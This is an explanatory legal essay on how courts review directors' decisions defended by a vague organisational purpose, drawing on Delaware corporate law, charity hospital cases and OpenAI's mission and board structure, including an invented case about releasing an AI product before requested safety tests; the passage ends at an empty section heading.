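# How courts review directors' decisions made in the name of a vague purpose

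## How courts judge directors, and why a vague purpose is a problem

A board of directors heads a corporation. It chooses the chief executive, approves large decisions and is responsible for how the organisation uses its money. Businesses have boards, and so do most sizeable American charities, which are usually corporations too. Because directors manage things on behalf of others, they have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in other people's interest, or for a stated purpose, rather than for themselves. Someone who believes that directors have broken these duties may be able to sue. A judge then has to decide how closely to examine a choice the directors made, perhaps years earlier and with better knowledge of the organisation than the judge has.

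Directors who have to defend a decision often say that it served the organisation's purpose. A decision defended this way is a mission judgment. If the purpose is to run a hospital in a particular town, a judge can check the defence fairly easily. The purpose of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Its directors could probably claim that almost any decision serves that purpose, including one that makes them rich.

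Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated. Its Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury, hears most disputes about directors. California law also matters because OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets there.

### What directors owe

Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a guide for practising lawyers, names two core duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding, so a director who votes on a merger without reading the papers has a problem of care. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the organisation's interest ahead of their own. A director who votes for a merger because the buyer has promised her a job has a problem of loyalty, even if she has read all the papers and the merger is a good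 one.

Good faith means honestly aiming at the organisation's proper ends. It concerns the director's state of mind, and in Delaware it is part of the duty of loyalty, so a director can be disloyal without gaining financially. Bad faith is difficult to prove. In a 2009 case about the sale of a chemical company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the question was whether the directors had "utterly failed to attempt" to get the best price, not whether they had done everything they should have done.

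The difference between care and loyalty also affects whether directors must pay damages. Delaware allows a corporation's charter to free directors from paying damages for a breach of care. Under such a charter, a plaintiff who wants money from a director must show disloyalty or bad faith.

### Conduct and review

The standard of conduct is what the law tells directors to do. The standard of review is the test a court applies afterwards, and it is often more lenient. Directors can therefore fall short of the standard of conduct without being held liable, much as drivers can go slightly over the speed limit without getting a ticket. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) explained the distinction at length in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a dispute over the emergency financing of a student lender, because the outcome could have depended on it.

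The gap between directors' duties and what courts enforce is clearest in the duty of care. Directors must use reasonable care, but under the most lenient standard of review, a court finds a breach only if they were grossly negligent, which Delaware judges treat as close to recklessness. A director who was merely careless therefore wins the case despite falling short of the duty.

Open Casebook, an online text for law students, gives the usual reason why courts defer to directors. Directors know the business better than a judge does, and they had more information than a trial can reproduce. The text acknowledges that this deference lets some bad acts go unpunished.

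### Delaware's three standards of review

The business judgment rule is the default standard of review and the most lenient. A court presumes that the directors were informed, disinterested and acting in good faith, and if the presumption holds, the court does not ask whether their decision was right. "Disinterested" means having no personal stake in the decision that the law counts as a conflict of interest. To overcome the rule, a plaintiff usually has to prove that most of the directors behind the decision had such a stake or were beholden to someone who did, that they were grossly negligent, or that they acted in bad faith. Otherwise the plaintiff must prove waste, an exchange so one-sided that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Plaintiffs seldom prove waste because, in the formula Cook repeats, the company must have received "nothing whatsoever for what it gave".

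Enhanced scrutiny is the middle standard. Delaware courts use it when a situation can distort the judgment of people with no obvious conflict and the directors are intruding on a choice that belongs partly to the stockholders. The standard example is the sale of control of a company, where an executive may favour the bidder who will keep him on. The judge examines whether the directors' goal and means were each reasonable, and whether the means fitted the goal. The plaintiff must first allege specific facts suggesting that the directors acted outside the range of reasonableness. If the case reaches trial, the directors must show that they acted within it.

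Reasonableness is a harder test than the business judgment rule, which requires only a rational basis. The law firm Morris James, in *Court Of Chancery Explains Standard of Review*, calls this contrast a particularly helpful part of a 2014 Chancery decision. An explanation can make enough sense for a decision to be rational but still be too weak to make it reasonable. Even so, the judge does not choose the best option for the company. Earlier Delaware judges warned that the standard does not let courts second-guess "reasonable, but debatable, tactical choices" that directors make in good faith.

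Entire fairness is the strictest standard. It typically applies when a majority of disinterested and independent directors did not approve the transaction. The plaintiff must first establish the conflict and allege facts that point to unfair dealing and an unfair price. The burden then shifts to the directors to prove that both the process and the price were fair.

Plaintiffs can lose even under strict review. In *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery judged the sale of a software company in which the preferred stockholders received $52.2 million and the common stockholders received nothing, according to a summary by the corporate-services firm CSC. (Preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually hold, carries a right to be paid first.) Nearly all the directors had a conflict of interest, and the sale process was unfair. The directors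 still won because, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2013) explained to its clients, the common stock had been worth nothing at the time of the sale, so its holders had received what they were owed.

### Whom or what directors serve

What a judge looks for in a director's decision depends on the organisation's legal form. This is separate from how closely the judge examines the decision.

The directors of an ordinary corporation serve the corporation and its stockholders. They must try to increase its long-term value for the stockholders as "residual claimants", who are entitled to whatever is left once everyone with a fixed claim has been paid. Directors may treat employees, customers or the neighbourhood well, but the law allows this only as a means of increasing that value.

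A charity that is a nonprofit corporation has no stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that its directors owe the same duties of care and loyalty, but to the charity's purposes. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that because a charity exists for a limited purpose and not for business in general, the people in charge of it have a "special duty" to further that purpose and protect the charity's assets. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the board of the OpenAI nonprofit owes its duties to the nonprofit itself, to the mission, and to the public beneficiaries. None of these can vote, and under OpenAI's original bylaws only the sitting directors could elect or remove directors. Typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can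 sue.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is Delaware's version of the benefit corporation. It is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. By statute, its directors have a balancing duty, which requires them to weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. MPower, the lender in *Drakes Landing*, is a PBC whose mission is to give international students the chance to study in the United States. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic is another, and its stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

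In California law, a "public benefit corporation" is a kind of nonprofit, so the term needs care in Californian documents. The state's registration form for charities, which OpenAI filed in 2017, includes the phrase "charitable (public benefit) corporation". Both meanings appear within a few lines of the 2025 memorandum. In one recital, OpenAI's commercial arm is about to become a "for-profit public benefit corporation", and in the next, the Attorney General protects the assets of "charitable trusts and public benefit corporations", which are nonprofits. The abbreviation PBC is best kept for the Delaware for-profit company.

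The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, a for-profit PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two share one mission, and the Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

In September 2026, every Foundation director except the computer scientist Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates. These directors therefore owe a duty to the mission when they act for the Foundation, but must generally weigh that mission against stockholders' financial interests when they act for the company. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group doubted that even conscientious directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles separate.

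### OpenAI's purpose

The phrase about all of humanity is not in OpenAI's founding document, a certificate of incorporation dated 8 December 2015 and included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The certificate states that the corporation's specific purpose is to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to ...". It also states that the resulting technology "will benefit the public", that the corporation will seek to open source it "when applicable", and that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The federal judge in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), Elon Musk's suit against the company, quoted these words as OpenAI's founding purpose.

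Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter signed by law professors, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, traces the later, better-known wording to amended articles of April 2020, which give the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

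The change matters to a court. A judge can find out whether an organisation has funded research and distributed technology. "Benefits all of humanity" describes an outcome for everyone alive, and perhaps for people not yet born, but gives no indication of how to tell whether a decision brings it closer. The word "safe" is also missing. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that because neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's refers explicitly to safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

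### The missing yardstick

Each Delaware standard of review depends on knowing what goal the directors were supposed to pursue. A decision can only be rational in relation to some goal. Enhanced scrutiny involves comparing the directors' means with their goal, and entire fairness involves judging whether a price was fair. In an ordinary corporation the goal is stockholder value, which can be measured in money. The judge in *Trados* could therefore work out what the common stock was worth before the sale, compare that with what its holders got, and reach a verdict.

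"Long-term value" is a rough standard, and a board that raises wages or pays for a local school can usually explain that doing so will eventually benefit the stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites scholars who think the public benefit corporation form is nearly redundant because the business judgment rule already protects most directors who look after other people. But a board that sells the company for $50 a share when it has an offer of $60 must explain to the court why stockholders should receive $10 less per share.

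Humanity has no equivalent of a share price, so a judge would have to decide which people count, over what period, and how much risk to some of them a benefit to others can justify. OpenAI's history shows how broadly such a purpose can be interpreted, because both removing its chief executive, Sam Altman, and restoring him could be defended in terms of the mission. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and a former director said afterwards that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Altman was back within days. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers described the employees who had backed him as "mission-driven" and the nonprofit as "stronger than ever".

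Competition raises the same difficulty, because the mission can justify either racing or giving up the race. In that letter, OpenAI argued that it had to raise more capital, because otherwise far richer companies with no charitable commitment would overtake it and the mission would suffer. But its Charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values, puts safety first and comes close to building AGI before it does.

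A vague purpose also weakens the inquiry into good faith. If good faith means aiming at the organisation's proper ends, a very wide purpose makes almost any aim look proper, and a director who acted from self-interest can give the same account as one who did not. A wide purpose still sets some limits. The ban on private gain in the founding certificate would rule out a plain gift to a director, and Not for Private Gain argues that the text excludes much more. It reads the text as making the building of AGI, and the profits from it, subordinate to the public's interest in how AGI turns out. The harder cases are decisions that enrich someone and also have a respectable argument behind them.

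### An invented case

Suppose a company with OpenAI's purpose has a board of seven and a new AI product ready. The directors can release it now or wait three months for safety tests that the company's own experts want. Releasing it now would add $8 billion to the company's value. The directors vote to release it now, and they record in the minutes that early access benefits humanity.

Real boards face decisions of this kind. At the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for information had led to delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain points out that the dates of those delays and the reasons for them are not public.

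The invented case has three versions:

- **Version A.** No director owns shares in the company.
- **Version B.** Four of the seven directors each own 0.1% of the company. A thousandth of $8 billion is $8 million, so that is what immediate release is worth to each of them. The four are a majority.
- **Version C.** No director owns shares, but three of the seven owe their positions to a chief executive who does. The three are one vote short of a majority.

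The product, the experts' request and the sentence in the minutes are the same in every version.

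## The view that courts should check how directors decide, not whether they served the mission

On this view, courts should leave a purpose that nobody can measure to the directors. A judge would ask only whether the directors informed themselves, whether most of them had a personal stake, and whether they acted honestly. If nothing is wrong on those points, the judge would let the decision stand, even if it looks foolish. Delaware judges already review decisions at ordinary companies this way under the business judgment rule, and supporters see no reason to look harder at a company because its purpose is grander.

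### Why judges hold back

Few judges have run a company. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a dispute over the Ford Motor Company's profits, the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that "the judges are not business experts."

Courts also review a decision late, when everyone knows how it turned out. In August 1995 Disney announced that it had hired Michael Ovitz, one of the most powerful agents in Hollywood, as its president. Its share price rose 4.4% in a day, adding more than $1 billion to the company's value. Ovitz lasted fourteen months, and his contract gave him about $130 million when he left. Stockholders sued over that money, and the case came to trial in 2004, when it was hard to remember that investors had welcomed the hire. It ended with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). Judge Ralph Winter had warned of this problem in *Joy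 v. North* (1982), a federal appeals case about a bank's bad loans, writing that a reasoned decision may seem "a wild hunch viewed years later against a background of perfect knowledge".

Fear of liability can also make directors too cautious. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has an even chance of bringing in $300 million or nothing. On average it gains $50 million, so the stockholders should want it. But a director who earns $200,000 a year, and who would have to repay the $100 million if the project failed, would be foolish to vote for it. Winter added that stockholders can spread their money over many companies, so that gains in some make up for losses in others. A rule that punishes risk may therefore hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Delaware's legislature acted on a similar worry when it let companies free directors from damages for carelessness and pay the legal costs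 of directors who acted in good faith.

Finally, courts are not the only check. Stockholders who dislike what a board has done can elect a different one, or sell their shares.

Corporate lawyers often argue for this view more combatively. The Lipton Archive's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Disney Case the Business Judgement Rule Prevails* (2006), a memo written days after the Disney ruling, welcomed the ruling as "reassurance" that attacks by activist stockholders and academics would not change Delaware's protection of directors' decisions.

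### The presumption, and how a plaintiff rebuts it

The usual wording of the business judgment rule comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). The court presumes that the directors acted "on an informed basis", in good faith, and in the "honest belief that ..." of their company. The presumption covers what the directors knew and believed, not whether their decision was good.

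*Aronson* shows how much a plaintiff has to overcome. Harry Lewis owned stock in Meyers Parking System, whose board had given a five-year employment contract to Leo Fink, a director aged 75. Fink would receive $150,000 a year and a bonus, then consulting fees for life, and the pay would continue even if he became unable to work. He owned 47% of the stock and, according to Lewis, had chosen every director. The court still held that Lewis had not alleged enough, and sent the case back so he could try again. It was not enough that Fink had picked the directors, because that is "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director". Lewis needed facts showing that they had done as Fink wished instead of using their own judgment. The court has since replaced the case's test for when a stockholder may sue without first asking the board to act, but judges still quote the opinion's wording of the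 presumption.

A plaintiff who wants to rebut the presumption can work through these steps:

1. **Find out whether there was a decision.** The rule protects choices, including a deliberate choice to do nothing. Directors who never considered the matter cannot rely on it.
2. **Count the conflicted directors.** The judge goes through the board one by one. If they leave no independent majority, the court usually moves to entire fairness.
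3. **Attack the information.** Gross negligence in how the directors informed themselves can defeat the presumption, though most charters still spare them damages.
4. **Attack the honesty.** The plaintiff must show bad faith, from documents, testimony or a decision so extreme that nothing else explains it.
5. **Attack the decision itself.** If everything else has failed, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational. According to a passage reprinted by Open Casebook, that means being "one logical approach to advancing the corporation's objectives".

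Plaintiffs must do much of this before seeing the company's internal papers, because a judge can dismiss a suit at the outset if it does not allege specific facts.

The Disney stockholders got past that stage but lost after a 37-day trial. Their best evidence concerned what the compensation committee knew about Ovitz's contract. The four members approved its terms at a one-hour meeting that also dealt with other business, and they had a summary of the terms but no draft contract. The committee's chairman had warned in writing that the stock options would "raise very strong criticism", but he had shown the warning only to Ovitz and to Disney's chief executive, Michael Eisner. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that the process fell short of best practice but agreed with the trial judge that it was not gross negligence.

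### What counts as bad faith

The stockholders also argued that deciding on so little information was bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument and explained what counts as bad faith.

A director who intends to harm the company acts in bad faith, which nobody disputed. Gross negligence alone is never bad faith. The court's main reason was statutory: if carelessness counted as bad faith, the legislature's permission to free careless directors from damages would be worthless. Between malice and carelessness the court recognised a further kind of bad faith, the "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities". It approved three examples that the trial judge had given, while leaving room for others:

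- a director intentionally acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests;
- a director acts with the intent to break the law;
- a director knows of a duty to act and intentionally does nothing.

The first example matters most for judgments about mission, because it covers a director who votes for one purpose and writes another in the minutes, even without a bribe or a conflict of interest. But it requires proof of what was in the director's mind.

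The court left open whether good faith was a separate duty until it decided *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) five months later. Stockholders of AmSouth, a bank, lost a suit claiming that its directors had no adequate system for spotting breaches of banking law. According to Truth on the Market's *Loyal Directors in Delaware* (2007), the court held that without "red flags", good faith depended on whether the directors had tried to ensure that a reasonable reporting system existed. The court also made good faith part of the duty of loyalty. Hamilton (2007), in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Caremark; Says Good Faith Subsidiary Duty*, explained that a lack of good faith could no longer be an independent ground of liability.

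Treating good faith as part of the duty of loyalty widened that duty to cover directors who knowingly ignore their responsibilities, even when they gain nothing by it. *Stone v. Ritter and the expanding duty of loyalty*, an academic article, describes a continuum from carelessness to self-dealing. Good faith helps judges assess directors in the middle, whose objectivity is impaired but who have no stake of the traditional kind. A director in thrall to a founder might be one of them.

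### Directors with reasons other than money

Directors of ordinary companies also defend decisions by pointing to some wider good. The way judges have handled these cases is the closest thing business law has to a test of judgments about a mission.

In *Dodge v. Ford*, Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends although the company had a very large surplus. He planned to build a huge new plant and cut the price of his cars, and said his ambition was "to employ still more men, to spread the benefits of this industrial system". John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the stock, sued. The Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million because a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But it refused to stop the new plant, because expansion was a business matter. The Dodges had by then started making their own cars and had a use for the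 dividends, so Ford may have had a reason to withhold them that had little to do with spreading benefits.

Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs, refused to put lights in the team's stadium, although almost every other major-league club played at night and the Cubs were losing money. The plaintiff in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) alleged that Wrigley simply thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. The Illinois appeals court ruled for Wrigley and suggested business reasons for his decision, since a run-down neighbourhood might keep fans away in the long run and might reduce the value of the stadium. The court did not require proof that Wrigley had actually thought of these reasons, and it would not review the decision further without fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

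A Delaware court reached a similar result for a gift in *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969). A company had given stock worth $528,000 to a charitable foundation at the urging of the man who controlled the company. The judge upheld the gift because its size was reasonable, using the limit on tax deductions for charitable gifts as a guide. He argued, in very general terms, that the stockholders benefited because philanthropy helps to justify large private fortunes and so protects their owners in the long run.

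A recent example is Vice Chancellor Will's *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company* (2023). In 2022 Florida's legislature passed a bill restricting what schools could teach about sexual orientation and gender identity. Disney at first said nothing publicly, and its employees and creative partners protested. After a special board meeting, the company came out against the bill. Florida's governor and legislature then moved to take away Disney's power to govern the land around its Florida resort.

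Simeone, a stockholder, asked to inspect the company's records. He needed to show only a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, which Will described as the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, and he failed to do so. She also found that the purposes in his request were really his lawyers'. She held that speaking or staying silent on public policy was an ordinary business decision, and that a board may conclude that looking after its workforce is "rationally related" to long-term value. Simeone pointed out that several directors were involved with organisations that opposed the bill, but Will replied that involvement with a nonprofit does not in itself create a conflict. Under this approach, a director's convictions do not normally disqualify her, unlike owning shares in the company on the other side of a deal.

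In most of these cases the directors won because someone could link the good cause, however weakly, to a benefit for stockholders. Ford lost on the dividend because he all but denied any such link, and craigslist's controllers had the same problem in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). Judges rarely check how strong the link is. In practice this favors boards with good lawyers, who know what to put in the minutes.

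Judges do insist that directors serve their own company's stockholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), a stockholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, claimed that its directors had raised the company's profits at the expense of everyone else. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so directors who serve "stockholders" should avoid harming the economy on which all those companies depend. Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to the stockholders of their own company, as investors in that company.

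Laster was sceptical of McRitchie's idea partly because courts would have to decide whether directors had proved that their actions did not harm the economy as a whole. But he also said that founders who liked the idea could write it into their company's charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agreed with the result but objected that Laster's broad wording cast doubt on how far boards may choose to limit such harms.

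### A charity's board under corporate standards

All those companies had stockholders. In *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School for Deaconesses & Missionaries* (1974), Judge Gesell in Washington, D.C., faced the question of whether the same approach suits a charity. The school ran Sibley Memorial Hospital. Patients sued several of the hospital's trustees, who also held positions at banks and investment firms that did business with the hospital.

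For nearly twenty years two officers, the administrator and the treasurer, had run the hospital almost by themselves. New bylaws in 1960 created a finance committee and an investment committee, but neither met until 1971. The treasurer left much of the hospital's money in accounts at the trustees' banks. One current account that paid no interest usually held more than $250,000 and once grew to nearly $1 million. In 1971 more than a third of the almost $4 million the hospital had available to invest was in current accounts.

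Gesell had to choose between trust law and corporate law. A trustee, who holds property for others, is liable for simple negligence and may not delegate investment decisions. A corporate director may delegate if he supervises, and is often liable only for gross negligence. Gesell chose the corporate standard because he considered running a large charity "virtually indistinguishable" from running a business. The trustees failed even this looser standard. They had repeatedly accepted election to committees that did not meet, ignored the investment pages of the yearly audits, and voted for the charity to do business with their own institutions. He found no conspiracy and no sign that they had profited personally.

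Gesell imposed a mild remedy, refusing to remove the trustees or award damages. He ordered the hospital to adopt a written investment policy and the trustees to disclose their ties to financial firms. For five years the treasurer had to report all business with those firms to the board before each regular meeting. Every new trustee had to read the judgment.

Supporters of deference can argue from the case that corporate standards constrain directors somewhat even when there are no stockholders to monitor them, because a judge can establish that a committee never met. They can add that Gesell established this without taking a view on how a hospital ought to serve its purpose. For the same reason, the case is a limited precedent for judgments about mission. Methodist women had founded the school partly to bring health care to Washington's poor, and nobody asked Gesell to decide whether the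 hospital still did so.

### Many factors, one judgment

English law gives directors a longer list of things to consider. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way he considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). In doing so, he must have regard to matters including employees, the community and the environment.

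ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, tried to use these duties in 2023. It asked the High Court in London for permission to sue Shell's directors on the company's behalf, arguing that their plan for climate change was inadequate. Mr Justice Trower refused. ClientEarth had proposed more specific duties, such as a duty to give climate risk appropriate weight, and he thought these conflicted with the directors' freedom to decide how much weight each factor deserved. He said that a company of Shell's size has to reconcile many competing considerations, and that balancing them is "a classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere". ClientEarth had to show that the directors' approach was outside the range of reasonable responses.

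*ClientEarth v. Shell* suggests that a longer list of proper considerations does not by itself lead courts to review directors' decisions more closely. It can lead to looser review, because each item gives the directors another acceptable reason for what they did. A purpose like OpenAI's, which covers every interest of every person, is an extreme case of this.

### The rule takes the end for granted

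The business judgment rule is hard to apply to a mission because it developed around organisations whose end was already settled. In *Dodge v. Ford*, the Michigan court said that directors have discretion over the means of earning a profit, but that this discretion "does not extend to a change in the end itself". Whatever Cubs fans thought about lights, everyone in court agreed that the question was what would be good for the Cubs as a business. When the end is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, directors who choose the means are also deciding what the end is. One board may take it to mean cheap access next month and another to mean caution for ten years. A court that asks whether a decision is one logical way of advancing the objective will then rule out very little. The first of the Disney examples of bad faith becomes a weaker test for the same reason.

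Defenders have a good answer to part of this objection. If judges cannot tell whether Disney should have hired Ovitz, they are unlikely to know whether releasing an AI system early is good for humanity. Laster's worry about putting the whole economy on trial is stronger when a court would have to weigh the effects on everyone alive. The rule does check less than it used to, but it does not follow that a judge could check more.

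But some of the other arguments for deferring to corporate directors don't apply to boards that serve a mission. Stockholders can vote out a bad board, but Gesell noted that the Sibley board chose its own successors and that patients had no meaningful part in the hospital's affairs. The public that OpenAI is meant to benefit is in the same position. Winter's investors could put up with a reckless company because they owned shares in others, but people who live with the consequences of a dangerous AI system cannot diversify away from it. The arguments that remain are mainly about the limits of judges' abilities and the danger of hindsight. These are reasons for judges to stay out of the merits, but much weaker reasons for the public to trust the board.

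### The release decision

In Version A of the invented case, no director owns shares. A plaintiff who works through the steps has little chance of winning. The board voted, so it made a decision, and no director had a stake in it. If the directors had read and discussed the experts' request for three months of tests, they were informed. If they never saw it, the plaintiff might show gross negligence, but a typical charter would rule out damages, and by then the product would be on the market. The plaintiff could still win by showing dishonesty, for example with an email in which a director says that the decision is about the $8 billion and that the sentence on humanity is for the lawyers. Without evidence like that, the court would uphold the vote without asking whether early release benefited humanity. People who hold this view think that is the right result.

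In Version B, four of the seven directors each stand to gain $8 million. If the company is an ordinary one, they still win, as they did in Version A. In a passage quoted by the law professor Andrew Gold, the trial judge in the Disney case described the classic disloyal director as one who is on both sides of a deal or who "receives a personal benefit not shared by all the shareholders". The four directors gain in proportion to their shares, as every stockholder does. Their shares give them a reason to do what they are supposed to do anyway, so the presumption stands.

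Suppose instead that the directors owe their duty to the mission, as a charity's directors do. Then the $8 million is a benefit that the people they serve do not share, and four of the seven directors, a majority, are conflicted. A similar question arose in *McRitchie*, where the plaintiff called holdings like Mark Zuckerberg's roughly $67.6 billion of Meta stock a conflict of interest. Laster recognised that this depended on whom the directors were supposed to serve. Here that was Meta's own stockholders, so the claim failed. A court therefore cannot finish the second step, counting the conflicted directors, until it has decided what the organisation is for.

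If the court found a conflict in Version B, the four would probably have to prove that their decision was entirely fair, unless they could use section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute, which protects some conflicted decisions that disinterested directors approve. The court could make them explain in detail why they had overruled the company's own experts. Proving a fair price would be harder, because humanity neither paid nor received a price.

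## The view that a charity's stated purpose binds its directors

On this view, the purpose stated in a charity's founding document legally binds its directors. They may choose how to pursue it, but they may not replace it with another, even a better one, and a judge decides whether they have done so. The directors of a business can justify supporting a good cause by linking it to profit, but a charity's directors can rely only on the stated purpose, which is usually a sentence or two long.

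### Why the words bind

Donors give a charity money, and the government exempts it from tax, because of what it has promised to do. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, wrote in the online magazine ProMarket in 2025 that a nonprofit's purpose is "a binding commitment made to the public". OpenAI's promise also attracted staff. Former employees told a court that the nonprofit had committed itself to its purpose in order to recruit and keep the best people in the field. Donors and researchers who relied on that commitment cannot get back the money they gave or the years they worked.

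The stockholders of a shoe company can agree to turn it into a bank, but the public that a charity serves has no way to agree to such a change. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York case about the sale of a hospital, Justice Bernard Fried observed that a charity has no owners with money at stake to watch its directors. On this view, the stated purpose serves as the check on directors in place of owners, and a state attorney general can go to court to enforce it.

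Lawyers call directors' obligation to follow a charity's stated purpose the duty of obedience. Fried, borrowing from a practitioners' treatise, described it as a duty to "be faithful to the purposes and goals" of the organisation.

A court that enforces the duty first decides for itself whether the directors' act falls within the charity's purpose, based on the founding document and what the charity has done over the years. If it does, the court asks whether the directors' choice was reasonable, and on that question it defers to them much as it would to the directors of a business.

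Judges seldom state the test this clearly, but both parts appear in *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case about a family foundation. The Delaware Supreme Court wrote that a court "cannot second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by the people who run a charity. It added that any action posing "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals would be *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's powers.

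A plaintiff who shows that an act falls outside a charity's purpose need not show that the directors were grossly careless or dishonest, as the Disney stockholders spent 37 days trying to do. Palmiter (2011), in *Duty of Obedience*, notes that when directors exceed a corporation's powers, courts today typically use remedies other than damages. A judge who is only going to stop a transaction has less reason to care what the directors were thinking.

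### Two hospitals

Queen of Angels Hospital opened in Los Angeles in 1927. In 1971 its board leased the building to a company of hospital entrepreneurs for 25 years, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year, later rising to at least $1 million. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in East and South Central Los Angeles. The California Attorney General objected, and in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977) the state's Court of Appeal agreed with him.

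The judges held that the corporation could run clinics alongside its hospital but could not give up the hospital for them. The directors had a respectable argument from the text, because the articles of incorporation allowed the corporation to furnish medical treatment of every kind and to perform acts of "Christian charity particularly among the sick and ailing". The judges accepted that these words covered clinics, but they read the articles as a whole. The corporation's name described a hospital, the clause on revenue was written on the assumption that a hospital would go on operating, and clinics were not mentioned. The judges also considered that for 44 years the corporation had run a hospital without a break, told the tax authorities that this was its business, and asked the public for money on that basis.

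The court was willing to assume that the clinics were just as good a use of the money, and held that this did not matter. It relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 case in which trustees wanted to turn an osteopathic college into a conventional medical school. Nobody in *Holt* had suggested that teaching conventional medicine was a less worthy purpose. The Queen of Angels board could either keep the hospital or abandon it and let the assets pass to the successors named in the articles.

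The same board had also agreed to pay pensions to the nuns. Their order had claimed $16 million for past work at the hospital, and the directors settled by promising $200 a month to every nun in the order over 70, whether or not she had ever worked there. That came to $309,600 a year. The trial judge found that the order had made its claim in good faith but had no reasonable basis for it, and that paying would divert charitable assets. The appeal court agreed. Under the Disney test of bad faith, the directors' sincerity would probably have protected them from liability. Their sincerity did not save the pensions, but the trial judge also thought the settlement was a poor exercise of business judgment, so it might have failed an ordinary review too.

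The facts of the New York case were more complicated. Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital dated from 1869 and ranked among the best specialist hospitals in the country. In 1999 its board decided to close it, sell the buildings on East 64th Street to a property developer and the cancer centre Memorial Sloan Kettering, and use the proceeds for small diagnostic and treatment centres in poorer parts of the city. Under New York law, a charity of this kind that wants to sell substantially all its assets must satisfy a judge that the terms are fair and reasonable and that the sale will promote its purposes. Justice Fried heard thirteen days of evidence and refused to approve the sale.

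He traced how the idea had arisen. In October 1998 a group of the hospital's doctors complained to the board of a management crisis. The board's president, Lindsay Herkness, asked a senior surgeon to get the complaint withdrawn. When the surgeon refused, Herkness said he would sell the hospital if the doctors gave him a hard time. In January Sloan Kettering made an offer. The board hired an investment bank to advise on strategy and agreed to pay it 1% of the value of any deal that closed. At least two directors did not know that the bank would lose this fee if the hospital sold nothing. On 22 February the directors present voted unanimously to sell.

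Two other hospital groups then offered to keep the hospital open. Continuum would have covered all the hospital's losses for five years, and Lenox Hill would have contributed at least $3 million a year for ten years. The bank gave the board incomplete or mistaken accounts of both offers, and its representative refused to meet Continuum with the Attorney General's staff in the room.

The minutes of a December meeting at which twenty doctors spoke ran to one page and left out what the doctors said. The board's secretary testified that a corporate lawyer learns to keep minutes "sanitized". Fried ordered the hospital to produce the staff's notes of the meeting, which filled 26 single-spaced pages.

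Fried refused mainly because of the order in which the board had acted. A careful board would first have asked whether the city still needed the hospital and whether the hospital could survive, and only then considered a new purpose and a sale. This board learned what its land was worth, decided to sell, and then developed a mission that the sale would serve. Fried held that turning away from a charity's central mission should be an "option of last resort". He also found the terms unfair, because the board had valued the land but not the working hospital or its name.

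*Queen of Angels* was mostly about the wording of the charity's purpose. Much of Fried's judgment, by contrast, concerned how the directors had reasoned, and that part could apply to a charity with a vaguer purpose. But his judgment depended on an unusual statute that required the board to justify the sale to a judge before it happened. Most decisions of a charity's board, including a decision to launch a product, never go to a judge for approval.

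### Changing the purpose

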